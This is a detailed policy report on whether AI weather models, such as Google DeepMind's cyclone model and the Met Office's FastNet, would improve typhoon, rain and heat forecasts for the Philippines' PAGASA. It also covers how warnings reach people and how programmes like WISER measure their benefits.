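The hit rate is just as misleading by itself. Warning every day would raise it to 100%, with a false alarm ratio of 95%. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of preparing and the loss it prevents. If people prepare after all 45 warnings and avoid the whole loss on 15 of those days, preparing saves money overall if one loss costs more than three times as much as preparing once. That is probably true of pulling fishing boats ashore, but much less certain for closing every office in Manila.

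### Scoring amounts and probabilities

For quantities such as wind speed, the usual measure is root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average of the squared errors. If three forecasts are wrong by 10 km/h and a fourth by 50 km/h, the average error is 20 km/h but the root mean squared error is about 26 km/h, because squaring gives the largest error more weight. Blurred forecasts also score well on this measure, as FastNet's developers found, so a low figure doesn't guarantee realistic storms.

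Probability forecasts need a different measure, usually the Brier score. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

In the invented example, forecasting the yearly average every day, a 5.5% chance of heavy rain, would score 0.052. The service's warnings, read as 100% or 0%, are wrong on 35 days and score 0.096, which is much worse. Suppose the service instead forecast a 33% chance on the 45 warning days and 1.6% on the others, matching how often heavy rain fell on each kind of day. It would score 0.041, which is 21% better than the yearly-average forecast. Meteorologists call this percentage a skill score. The service would improve its score only by stating its confidence more accurately, using no new information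 about the weather.

An ensemble supplies probabilities like these if its forecasts are realistic. Forecasters check this by taking all the days when it gave an event, say, a 30% chance and seeing whether the event happened on about 30% of them.

### Typhoons

The best-tested AI model for cyclones comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers published their results in *Nature* in August 2026 with colleagues from the US National Hurricane Center and the Met Office. They tested the model on the storms of 2023 and 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The three-day forecasts were typically off by about 100 km in position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in wind speed. An extra day helps anyone planning an evacuation a great deal, but a 100 km error can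 still put the forecast landfall in the wrong province.

The 2026 season was a stricter test, because nobody knew the outcome when the model made its forecasts. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September it had the most accurate tracks of any publicly available model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. It also beat the National Hurricane Center's own track predictions in both oceans. In October it correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Isaias was the year's first Atlantic hurricane, so the Atlantic figures up to September came from weaker storms and cannot show how well the model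 predicts the strength of a severe one.

Google's success doesn't guarantee that other AI models will do well. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) makes this point about Google's competitors in the same storm, and it applies to FastNet too.

The track results seem to carry over to other oceans. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots (119 km/h) from all the world's cyclone regions. For each storm, they measured how much probability an ensemble had given to where the storm actually went. FGN, a general weather model from Google DeepMind that uses the same method as its cyclone model, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. GenCast beat the ECMWF ensemble on 78%, and shares this high cannot come from Atlantic storms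 alone.

Both Google models, however, underestimated storms' peak winds for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, by Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues at ECMWF (2026), describes the same persistent fault in AI models generally. This probably doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's own good results on storm strength, because its cyclone model also learned from the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, whereas Chalumeau and colleagues took FGN's winds from its ordinary weather maps. Google DeepMind says it does not yet fully understand why a model with a 28 km grid predicts strength so well.

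*DaYu-TC* (2026) describes a system built for this problem, in which a global AI model passes its forecasts to a regional one with finer detail. On 16 western Pacific cyclones from 2023, the system's three-day errors were 12% smaller than those of ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast for maximum wind and 26% smaller for central pressure. The advantage in wind held only from two to four days ahead, and 16 storms is a small sample. The regional model also cut the wind errors of three other global AI models by 23% to 29% without retraining, which may be the more useful result for PAGASA. A weather service might be able to keep the global model it prefers and add a regional one to improve the wind forecasts.

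There are still reasons for caution about the Philippines. Aircraft regularly fly into Atlantic hurricanes to measure their winds, but forecasters in the western Pacific mostly estimate a typhoon's strength from satellite images, so the values that forecasts are tested against are themselves uncertain. Typhoons that cross Luzon also pass over mountains that a 28 km grid represents poorly. Google DeepMind released the code and trained models in August for anyone to use, including for operational forecasting, so PAGASA could test them on recent Philippine typhoons.

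There is less evidence for the African countries the FCDO has in mind. Google DeepMind (2025) showed that an earlier version of its model predicted the path of Cyclone Jude, the storm that hit Malawi during a power shortage, almost seven days ahead. But examples chosen by a developer cannot show how often its model fails.

### Tropical rain and the Indian monsoon

PAGASA could borrow a design from India for testing rain forecasts. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* builds its test around one decision, when a farmer should plant. A farmer who plants after a brief early downpour can lose the crop when the ground dries out. The paper therefore defines the start of the rains as the first five-day wet spell that brings as much rain as a typical one in that place, and uses the monsoon's usual arrival date in Kerala, in the far south, to screen out false starts.

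The researchers compared six AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model and with the average start date in each area. They checked them all against rainfall maps based on 1,380 Indian rain gauges. They started forecasts on fixed dates, twice a week from May, so that the test could reveal false alarms from any model. Many evaluations miss false alarms because they start forecasts just before a known event.

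The rains start only once a year, so the main test period, 2019 to 2024, provided six examples for each area. To get more, the team also ran the open AI models on the years 1965 to 1978, before their training data begin. The initial conditions for those years are poorer because there were few satellite observations, but a country with old rainfall records could use the same method.

In central India's main monsoon zone, most models predicted the monsoon's onset up to 15 days ahead with errors about two days smaller than if forecasters had used the average onset date. They also missed fewer onsets, with a similar rate of false alarms. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the average date, although GenCast and ECMWF's physics-based model remained useful for about three weeks. The ensembles generally gave higher probabilities than the outcomes justified.

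No model was best on every measure or in every region. The AI models beat forecasts based only on the time of year, but they did not clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based model, which was among the strongest. Their advantage was that the team could rerun them over decades of past weather using little computing power.

The team chose ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines AI with physical equations, for the forecasts that India sent to farmers in 2025. That year the monsoon reached the south very early and then stalled for weeks. Both models' forecasts from 20 May captured the early rain and the dry spell of almost three weeks that followed across much of central India. This was an impressive live test, but it covered only one season.

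The Philippines could use India's method more readily than it could rely on India's results. The team scored forecasts for areas about 440 km across, and one such area would cover much of Luzon. The start of the monsoon is also easier to forecast than a thunderstorm over one valley, because it is a shift in winds across a whole continent. For daily rain over Africa, Nath and colleagues found only a modest gain.

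Extreme rain may offer more room for improvement. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical correction to each model and then measures how much information the corrected forecasts contain. In most settings, GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese AI model, carried more information about extremes, including extreme rain, than ECMWF's physics-based forecast. This measures potential, because the method fits the correction to the same data it uses for scoring. A weather service would have to fit its correction to past data, ideally from its own gauges, and would probably gain less.

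### Record-breaking weather

AI models learn from past weather, so they would be expected to struggle with conditions beyond anything on record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that they did worse than numerical models in such conditions, in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

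For every grid point and calendar month, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. The 2020 cases included 162,751 heat records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points.

Most of the AI models had smaller errors than ECMWF's physics-based model over all the weather of 2020, but the physics-based model had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors were larger when the weather broke the previous record by more.

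Several replies followed in October 2026, and Zhang helped to write one of them. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, pointed out that a test restricted to records that actually happened ignores false alarms. It has the same weakness as judging the invented rain service by its hit rate alone. They counted both kinds of error for 2022, at lead times from one to ten days:

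| Model | Heat records: hit rate | Heat records: false alarm ratio | Wind records: hit rate | Wind records: false alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 53% | 65% | 38% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 9% | 68% |
| Aurora | 27% | 29% | 10% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 18% | 50% | 4% | 76% |

The physics-based model caught about half the heat records, but roughly two-thirds of the records it predicted never happened. Aurora caught about a quarter and was usually right when it predicted one. The physics-based model ranks first on a score that ignores false alarms. Aurora generally ranks first on another score, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. That weighting would be a strange choice for typhoon warnings, where a miss can lead to deaths. For record winds, the physics-based model is the better choice for a service that most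 wants to avoid misses, since none of the AI models caught more than about a tenth of the records.

All four models in that comparison make single forecasts, and AI ensembles do much better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of Google's ensembles on the heat of 2022. Three days ahead, the ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI ensemble.

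A standard statistical correction closes part of that gap. With it, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the records in this way, although its Brier score was still worse than the AI models'. A weather service that doesn't yet correct its forecasts could improve them a lot before changing models. Both AI ensembles were worse than the physics-based one at forecasting ordinary temperatures in western Central Africa, which matters because the partnership plans to work in Africa.

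Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts against ERA5 and found that AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at nearly every lead time. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. For one Google model's two-day forecasts of record heat, about 99% of the improvement came from assigning lower probabilities to records that did not happen. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but such a model may be no better at warning of a heatwave that does arrive.

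Together, the replies overturn the broad claim that AI cannot forecast unprecedented heat, but they provide much less evidence about typhoons. The tests on record-breaking weather covered temperature and wind over land on fairly coarse grids, and left out rain. The main test by Zhang and colleagues also had few or no records in South-East Asia, although an extra test at other times of day included more there and gave the same ranking.

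### The international comparison

These studies are hard to reconcile partly because each team chose its own years, models and scores. The WMO's working group on weather modelling began the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) in late 2024 to put many models through the same test. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe its design and first results in *WP-MIP*. Eleven institutions have supplied ten-day forecasts that start every third day of 2024, so a full set contains 122 forecasts. Some sets start from the institution's own initial conditions and others from ECMWF's, so researchers can assess the quality of a model separately from that of its initial conditions.

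The Met Office takes part in WP-MIP with its physics-based model and a hybrid. For weather patterns larger than about 2,000 km, the hybrid nudges the physics-based model towards an AI forecast from a version of ECMWF's model. The physics-based model's equations calculate the finer detail. FastNet is not among the six AI models in the comparison, so WP-MIP cannot yet show how FastNet ranks.

The first results cover temperature about 5.5 km up and the energy of winds about 10 km up, not the weather villagers experience at ground level. Several AI models were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based model on temperature, and ECMWF's AI model was more accurate. But by day ten, all the AI models had lost energy in wind patterns smaller than about 2,000 km. The Chinese weather service's AI model had the lowest temperature errors after a week because it smoothed away the detail it could not predict.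 The Met Office's hybrid roughly matched the accuracy of ECMWF's physics-based model and kept far more detail than the AI models.

Every physics-based model in the comparison improved when it started from ECMWF's initial conditions, and Germany's model became as accurate as ECMWF's. PAGASA could therefore test better starting data in its existing models before concluding that it needs a new model.

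The project has not yet reported on cyclones or rain. Its organisers have collected daily forecasts for a separate study of cyclones, and they plan to have working forecasters judge rainfall maps without knowing which model produced them. PAGASA is not one of the 11 contributors, but the archive is open, so its staff could score the forecasts for the 2024 typhoons against Philippine records without running any models themselves.

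### Where "more accurate" is true

Brown's claim is true for typhoon tracks, where the best AI model gives forecasters roughly an extra day. But that model is Google's, and PAGASA already receives Google's cyclone forecasts, so it may have had much of the improvement before the partnership began. A British model would have to beat Google's forecasts, not just WRF's.

The claim also holds for extreme heat, provided the service uses an AI ensemble. It fails for a typhoon's peak winds with most general-purpose AI models, though specialised systems are closing the gap. For tropical rain, it depends on what the AI models are compared with. They can give an Indian farmer more information than the calendar does, but they have not clearly beaten ECMWF's physics-based model.

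The claim is untested for FastNet in the Philippines. The Met Office has published detailed results for just one hurricane. No known study has measured how well any AI model predicts typhoon rain over Philippine mountains, or how accurate storm surge forecasts based on its predicted winds would be. Before PAGASA installs anything, the Met Office could fill part of that gap cheaply by running FastNet on every western Pacific typhoon since 2023 and publishing its track and wind errors alongside those of Google's model, AIFS and PAGASA's own forecasts.

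## Turning forecasts into warnings that people act on

Even a more accurate forecast protects people only if they hear about it in time and can act on it. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, fewer than half of the people who receive a disaster warning can act on it, according to *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026).

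### From the forecaster to the household

A weather service first has to decide when to warn. If it warns too early, it may alert the wrong province, and if it waits for certainty, people run out of time. Suppose a typhoon is 36 hours from land when the latest observations come in, and a coastal town needs 24 hours to evacuate. The model takes three hours to run, forecasters take another three to issue a warning, local officials take four to decide what to do, and the warning takes six more to reach outlying villages. That leaves the villagers 20 hours, which is too few. An AI model that runs in 15 minutes would give them almost 23 hours, still too few. Halving the time it takes officials to decide and the warning to reach the villages would give them 25 hours, even with the slower model.

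Forecasters also have to tell people what the weather will do to them. Before Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, PAGASA warned of a storm surge of up to seven metres, but many people in Tacloban did not know what a storm surge was. Some survivors said they would have fled if they had heard the word "tsunami". In an impact-based forecast, PAGASA would have told them that the sea was likely to flood their street up to the roofs. To write one, a weather service needs to know where people live, how high the ground is and what similar storms have done, and most of that information belongs to other agencies. The Met Office has some relevant experience through WISER, which is supporting impact-based forecasting in South Asia from 2025 to 2030 (Shukla and Corbelli, *FCDO-Met Office collaboration with RIMES*).

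People are more likely to hear a warning if it is sent in several ways and in a language they speak. Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026) describes a tea farmer in Rwanda's Karongi district who learned of heavy rain 48 hours ahead through a system that used women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers. She had time to reinforce her terraces, clear the water channels and store her dried tea.

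She also had something useful to do and the means to do it. A family may believe a typhoon warning and still stay at home because they have no transport, the shelter is full or they fear someone will steal their boat.

### How many people have warnings

In March 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for early warning systems to protect everyone on Earth within five years. The WMO (2023) gives the deadline as the end of 2027. By November 2026, 136 countries (70%) reported having a system that covers several hazards, 17 more countries than in March 2025.

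That count includes countries with only part of a system. The UN divides early warning into knowing the risks, forecasting the hazard, spreading the warning and preparing people to respond. Only 64 countries can do all four, according to a draft of the UN's report cited by Jessop and colleagues. A fifth of the world's people still have no access to any early warning system, according to NewsNext's *One in five people still lack early warning systems* (2026).

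The UN is therefore very unlikely to reach everyone by the end of 2027, and the head of its disaster risk office has said so. CREWS (2026), the fund that paid for Malawi's AI pilot, aims to reach the people most at risk in the poorest countries and small island states by 2030.

Warning coverage varies greatly by region. In a 2025 poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, 80% of people who had been through a disaster in the previous five years said they had received at least one warning. The share was 95% in East Asia but only 47% in Central and Western Africa. In low-income countries, 48% of those who received a warning acted on it. If that figure also holds for Central and Western Africa, fewer than one in four people who had been through a disaster there received a warning and acted on it.

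The UN reports that disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with more complete warning systems. Warnings surely explain some of the difference, but these countries also tend to be richer, with stronger houses and better roads and hospitals, so the figure doesn't measure how many lives a new warning system would save.

### When a forecast is certain enough to act on

Suppose a stallholder can spend £2 to move her goods and so prevent a £10 loss if the market floods. Moving them costs £2 whether or not the flood comes. Leaving them costs, on average, £10 multiplied by the chance of a flood. The two are equal when the chance is 2/10, or 20%, so she should move her goods whenever the chance is higher than that. In general, acting pays when

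chance of the event > cost of acting / loss that acting prevents

Suppose that over 100 days the chance of a flood is 40% on 20 days and 5% on the other 80. The market would typically flood on eight of the 20 days and four of the 80, or 12 days in all.

| What the stallholder does | Cost of moving goods | Flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves them | £0 | £120 | £120 |
| Moves them every day | £200 | £0 | £200 |
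| Moves them when a flood is more likely than not | £0 | £120 | £120 |
| Moves them when the chance exceeds 20% | £40 | £40 | £80 |

A single forecast of the most likely outcome would be useless to her, because it would be "no flood" on all 100 days. She needs the probability of a flood, which an ensemble can supply. A service without an ensemble can estimate it more roughly by counting how often floods followed similar forecasts in its records.

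The probabilities also have to be right. If the market flooded on only two of the 20 days with a forecast chance of 40%, she would spend £40 to prevent £20 of losses. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* reports that AI ensembles had this fault in tests on the Indian monsoon, so the team behind India's 2025 forecasts combined two models and corrected their probabilities before sending anything to farmers.

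Her neighbours may need to make different decisions from the same forecast. A trader who can protect £10 of goods for 40p should do it every day, because the chance never falls below his threshold of 4%. Another, who would have to spend £5 to protect the same goods, should never do it, because the chance never reaches 50%. A weather service that publishes only "warning" or "no warning" applies the same threshold to all of them.

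The rule assumes that people can absorb the loss if they are wrong. A farmer with no savings could be ruined by planting too early, so he may sensibly wait until the rains are almost certain. When lives are at stake, the potential loss is so large that evacuation makes sense even if the probability of disaster is low. But a needless evacuation wastes money on transport and may make people less willing to leave next time.

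### What Indian farmers did with forecasts

The strongest evidence that people act on forecasts comes from a randomised trial in Telangana, in southern India, where farmers must decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 250 villages into three groups and surveyed about five farmers in each village. They gave farmers in 100 villages a forecast, offered insurance to those in 50 and did neither in the other 100.

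The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains, without using an AI weather model. Farmers learned that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June and that a dry spell would follow, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Tests on past years suggest that such forecasts are right about 73% of the time.

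The researchers first asked the farmers when they expected the rain. Some expected it as much as four weeks earlier than others. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so the forecast of an average start was bad news for farmers who expected early rain (the optimists) and good news for those who expected late rain (the pessimists). Compared with farmers in the control villages who held similar beliefs, the optimists planted 22% less land. The pessimists planted 21% more and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers who already expected an average start changed little. This pattern is convincing evidence that the forecast affected what farmers planted, because a visit from researchers would not by itself push optimists and pessimists in opposite directions.

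Insurance, by contrast, encouraged optimistic farmers to invest more, even though the season would be worse than they expected. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports that farmers were willing to pay as much for the forecast as for a policy that paid out about a fifth of average crop revenue after a late monsoon.

The benefits to living standards were smaller and less certain. Households that received the forecast ate 7% more food per person, measured by value. If the forecast had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 25. Farm profits did not clearly change in line with planting, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. The forecast was correct that year, but at 73% accuracy it would mislead farmers about one year in four. A one-season trial cannot show how much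 they would lose in such a year or whether they would trust the next forecast.

The FCDO was a partner in this trial, according to J-PAL, so the department already has good evidence that a useful forecast can change what people do.

#### Text messages to 38.8 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that the messages went out in five languages. Precision Development, a non-profit, designed the messages and tested them with farmers first, according to its *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025).

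The forecasts were local, which matters because news reports focus on the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of India, and Burlig and colleagues note that this date is a poor guide to when it arrives elsewhere. Many farmers in their trial had heard that the monsoon had started in the south and then waited for the rain to reach them, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. By the time the rain arrives, it can be too late to switch crops or look for work in a city.

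In telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. But the surveys had no control group, and farmers may have told government call centre staff what they thought the staff wanted to hear. The surveys also cannot show whether the changes led to better harvests. The 2025 programme is good evidence that a government can deliver AI forecasts on a huge scale, but the evidence that farmers gained from them is much weaker.

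The government planned to replace the pilot with its own national system for 2026. In May, India's weather service launched an AI monsoon model (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). On 15 May, the service forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). The monsoon arrived late instead (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño*), and the June rain was erratic.

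No known source links the Kerala error to the new AI model, and no known survey or trial shows how farmers used the AI forecasts in 2026. However, Saha and colleagues found that small farmers were short of good local advice. A survey of the farmers who received forecasts in both years could show how much they still trust the forecasts after a bad season.

### Paying people before the disaster

Some people believe a warning but cannot afford to act on it. Aid agencies increasingly help them before a forecast disaster rather than after it, an approach they call anticipatory action. An agency agrees in advance what forecast will release the money, such as a 50% chance that a river will rise above a certain level within five days. It also lists the recipients and sets the money aside, so that it does not have to appeal for funds when a disaster is imminent.

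In 2025 agencies acted early in this way 146 times in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people, according to Global Issues. They had 262 plans for early action ready, 70% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *UN Report Links More Comprehensive Warning Systems to Lower Disaster Mortality* (2026). These figures don't measure how much people benefited.

Some of the best evidence that acting on forecasts helps people comes from Bangladesh. In July 2020, after forecasts of severe flooding along the Jamuna River, the UN paid more than 23,000 households about $53 each. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople et al., 2021) compared recipients with similar households that had not received the money, and found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer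 assets. Clemens Gros and colleagues (2019) had found similar benefits for food and debt when the Red Crescent paid about 1,000 households before floods in 2017.

Neither study allocated the payments at random, so the recipients may have differed from other households in ways the researchers could not measure. Both also mainly compared cash with no cash, so they show that money helps people through a flood but provide much less evidence about how much more it helps when paid before the flood rather than after.

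If the forecast is wrong, a poor family can still use an early payment, whereas an unnecessary evacuation is mostly a waste. An agency can therefore reasonably pay out at a lower probability of flooding than a mayor would need to evacuate a town, as long as enough money remains for the next flood.

Agencies can also provide practical help. Before Tropical Cyclone Gezani hit Madagascar in February 2026, the Malagasy Red Cross took warnings door to door and helped people evacuate. It reached 80,000 to 100,000 people.

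### Storm warnings for southern African cities

Forecasters can follow a typhoon for days, but a thunderstorm may flood a street within an hour or two of forming. The UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science and the University of Leeds have led a £2 million WISER project on early warnings for urban communities in South Africa, Zambia and Mozambique, according to the Met Office. The team includes meteorologists, economists and specialists in working with forecast users.

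The project relies on nowcasts. In the simplest kind, a computer compares successive satellite images, works out where each storm is heading and projects it along the same path. This works well for about the first hour, then becomes less accurate because some storms die out and new ones form. Leeds researchers are trying to improve on it in a related project, Nowcasting with Artificial Intelligence for African Rainfall (NAIAR). An AI nowcasting model can learn from past images how storms grow and decay, as well as how they move.

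The Met Office describes what the two projects are for but gives no measured results, such as how many people received the warnings, how much notice they had and what they did with it. Without those figures, the projects show what Britain is willing to fund in this area, but we can't tell how much the Philippines could expect to gain.

Even a few more hours' warning of a storm would help people a lot. Forecasters in much of Africa get only two to three hours' notice of the most dangerous storms, according to *Funding boost for early storm warning initiative* (Indaco, 2026). ThunderTrace, a project by the research group AfriClimate AI, aims to raise that to six hours or more. In two hours, a family in a low-lying settlement can lift their belongings off the floor and fetch the children, but with six hours they may be able to leave before dark. ThunderTrace received new funding from Google's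 charitable arm in November 2026, and the team hopes African weather services will use it daily within three years. Ghana's weather service is helping to design it, which should make forecasters more likely to use it.

### How warnings fail

False alarms can lead to deaths later. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. A weather service cannot solve this just by warning less often, because it would miss more storms. It can tell people how likely the danger is, and explain afterwards why a storm turned away.

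Other warnings never reach the people who need them. India's text messages could reach only farmers whose phone numbers the ministry had. Cell broadcast is better for emergencies because a phone mast sends the message to every compatible phone in range, so no numbers are needed and a busy network doesn't delay it as it does text messages. Only 38 countries have it fully working, and another 17 are close. The UN estimates that $500 million would extend it to every country and maintain it for three years. But it misses anyone without a phone, a charged battery or a working mast, and typhoons often bring down power lines and masts, so radio, loudspeakers and volunteers are still needed.

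In a suburb of Lima, more than 60 volunteers help measure rainfall and report it to the authorities by WhatsApp. One of them, Raquel Izarra, told Jessop and colleagues that people sometimes stop because they have to earn a living, and that in poorer areas even the monthly phone bill can be hard to pay.

Some disasters happen too fast for official warning systems. In August 2026 a glacier collapsed in Nepal and sent a torrent down a valley that had flood warning systems. The water swept many people away before they could send the data that would have triggered an alert. Phone calls from people further up the valley saved some lives. Rajendra Dawadi, a headmaster, evacuated 900 pupils without an official alert and said they would all have died if he had waited for one.

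### Who should have the authority to warn

PAGASA should remain the only body that issues official weather warnings in the Philippines. A warning can close schools and ports and send thousands of people to shelters, so a single body has to make the decision and answer for it publicly. PAGASA is part of the government, and senators can question its administrator about its mistakes, whereas Google and Atmo answer mainly to shareholders and customers.

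Competing warnings would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a company warns a town about a typhoon and PAGASA does not. Residents can't tell whether the two disagree about the weather or both see a 25% chance of disaster but have different thresholds for warning. If the company is wrong, people may also trust PAGASA less.

There is still a good case for letting private companies publish as many forecasts as they like. Google's cyclone tracks are better than those of most official models, so keeping them from the public would be hard to justify. Companies can also tailor advice to one farm or shipping route, which a public body rarely has the staff to do. Official services do not reach everyone, and fewer than 10% of the Telangana farmers got weather information from the government before the trial. A private forecast also gives people some protection if an official service is slow, short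 of money or under political pressure to play down a threat.

The law can treat forecasts and warnings separately. Companies could publish forecasts, and their apps would pass on warnings from PAGASA, the Philippine weather agency, unchanged. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for warnings, already lets phones, broadcasters and websites carry the same official message. The law should still let people tell their neighbours about a flood they can see, as people did in Nepal.

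The Met Office should follow the same rule. It should send its AI forecasts to PAGASA's forecasters, tell them honestly how often those forecasts are wrong, and let PAGASA decide whether to warn the public.

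## Paying for the work and measuring its benefit

Someone has to pay for the models, specialists and warnings for as long as PAGASA needs them. The FCDO's main evidence that such work is worth the money is WISER, the programme it cited in June as its track record with the Met Office. The Met Office, which was managing the programme itself, reported that every £1 spent on WISER in Africa produced £7 to £26 in benefits. But independent evaluators later found too little data to show how much people had gained.

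### What WISER has done since 2015

WISER began in East Africa, spread to South Asia in 2018 and now has programmes in three regions. The dates and budgets below come from the annexes to *Weather and Climate Information Services*, an independent evaluation by Conroy, McDonald and colleagues (2024).

| Programme | Dates | Where | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISER 1 and 2 | 2015–2022 | Mainly East Africa | £31.8 million |
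| Asia Regional Resilience to a Changing Climate (ARRCC), Met Office part | 2018–2022 | South Asia | £18 million |
| WISER Middle East and North Africa | 2022–2026 | Middle East and North Africa | £5 million |
| WISER Africa | 2022–2027 | Africa | £15.7 million |
| WISER Asia Pacific | 2023–2029 | Indo-Pacific | £18 million |

The budgets total £88.5 million, or about £6 million a year. The first phase tried out five small projects between 2015 and 2017. Another 12 followed, including storm forecasts for boats on Lake Victoria, forecasts for people in informal settlements in Kenya and Tanzania, and training for radio journalists. In South Asia, the work included warnings of wheat disease. WISER mostly involved training forecasters and getting forecasts to people, so it provides more evidence about the later stages of the partnership's work than about AI.

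The two African phases improved the resilience of 8.2 million people and helped them avoid £207.5 million of losses, according to the Met Office's *Weather and Climate Information Services (WISER)*. The same document reports that 3.3 million households could get new or better information and that 482,219 households received support to use it in decisions. At five people per household, the supported households contained about 2.4 million people, so most of the 8.2 million must have come from a wider count. That count may have included people who benefited indirectly. The Lake Victoria project counted 1.39 million such people, along with 214,877 who benefited directly.

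The reported savings are also high compared with the original plan. The *WISER* page on DevTracker, the FCDO's aid database, says the programme aimed to make 24 million people more resilient by 2030 and prevent over £190 million of damage. By 2021 the programme had reported benefits for about a third of that number of people, but its reported savings already exceeded the target. That works out at £25 per person instead of the planned £8. Either the forecasts were worth three times as much to each person as the FCDO expected, or the economists estimated the benefits more generously than the planners had.

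### Where £7 to £26 comes from

The Met Office's *WISER makes progress in Africa*, which marked the end of the second phase in September 2021, gives the range of £7 to £26 and a total of over £200 million, but not how they were calculated. The figures come from the programme's own study, and the Met Office's *MEL* page lists the results among WISER's monitoring documents.

Dividing the £207.5 million total by the £31.8 million budget gives a return of about £6.50 per £1, slightly below the bottom of the range. A return of £26 per £1 on the whole budget would have meant benefits of more than £800 million, so £26 cannot be the average return if the total is right. The range may come from different projects, different assumptions or a narrower definition of cost.

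Economists value a forecast by adding up the losses people avoid and the extra income they earn, including benefits without a market price, such as lives saved. They then compare the total with the cost. The calculation needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. The UK Climate Resilience Programme's *Met Office Valuation study Method and Case Studies* (2021) makes estimating the counterfactual a separate step and finishes with a check for bias. A companion document from the same programme, *Guidance for valuation of climate services* (2021), builds on WISER's own guidance, so the people running WISER knew how such a study should work.

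The Lake Victoria project, HIGHWAY, has the most detailed results. The Met Office's *HIGHWAY (High Impact Weather Lake System)* summary estimates that the project reduced weather-related deaths on the lake by about 30%, or 312 a year, and was worth $44 million a year. It also gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 16 to 1 and a net benefit of $73 million, which imply costs of about $5 million and total benefits of about $78 million. That total is less than two years of benefits at the annual rate, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that the benefits last for decades. It doesn't depend on a high value per life either, since each avoided death would count for only about $141,000 even if the whole $44 million came from avoided deaths.

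The result depends on whether the 312 people would otherwise have died. In *Taking the HIGHWAY to Save Lives on Lake Victoria*, Roberts, Goodman and colleagues (2022) wrote only that a 30% reduction in drownings was "likely". They also reported that about 75% of people were using the forecasts to decide whether and when to travel. That makes a reduction plausible, but the project did the study itself. The evaluation lists, among HIGHWAY's data, a survey of drownings in the Kenyan part of the lake but none for the much larger Ugandan and Tanzanian parts.

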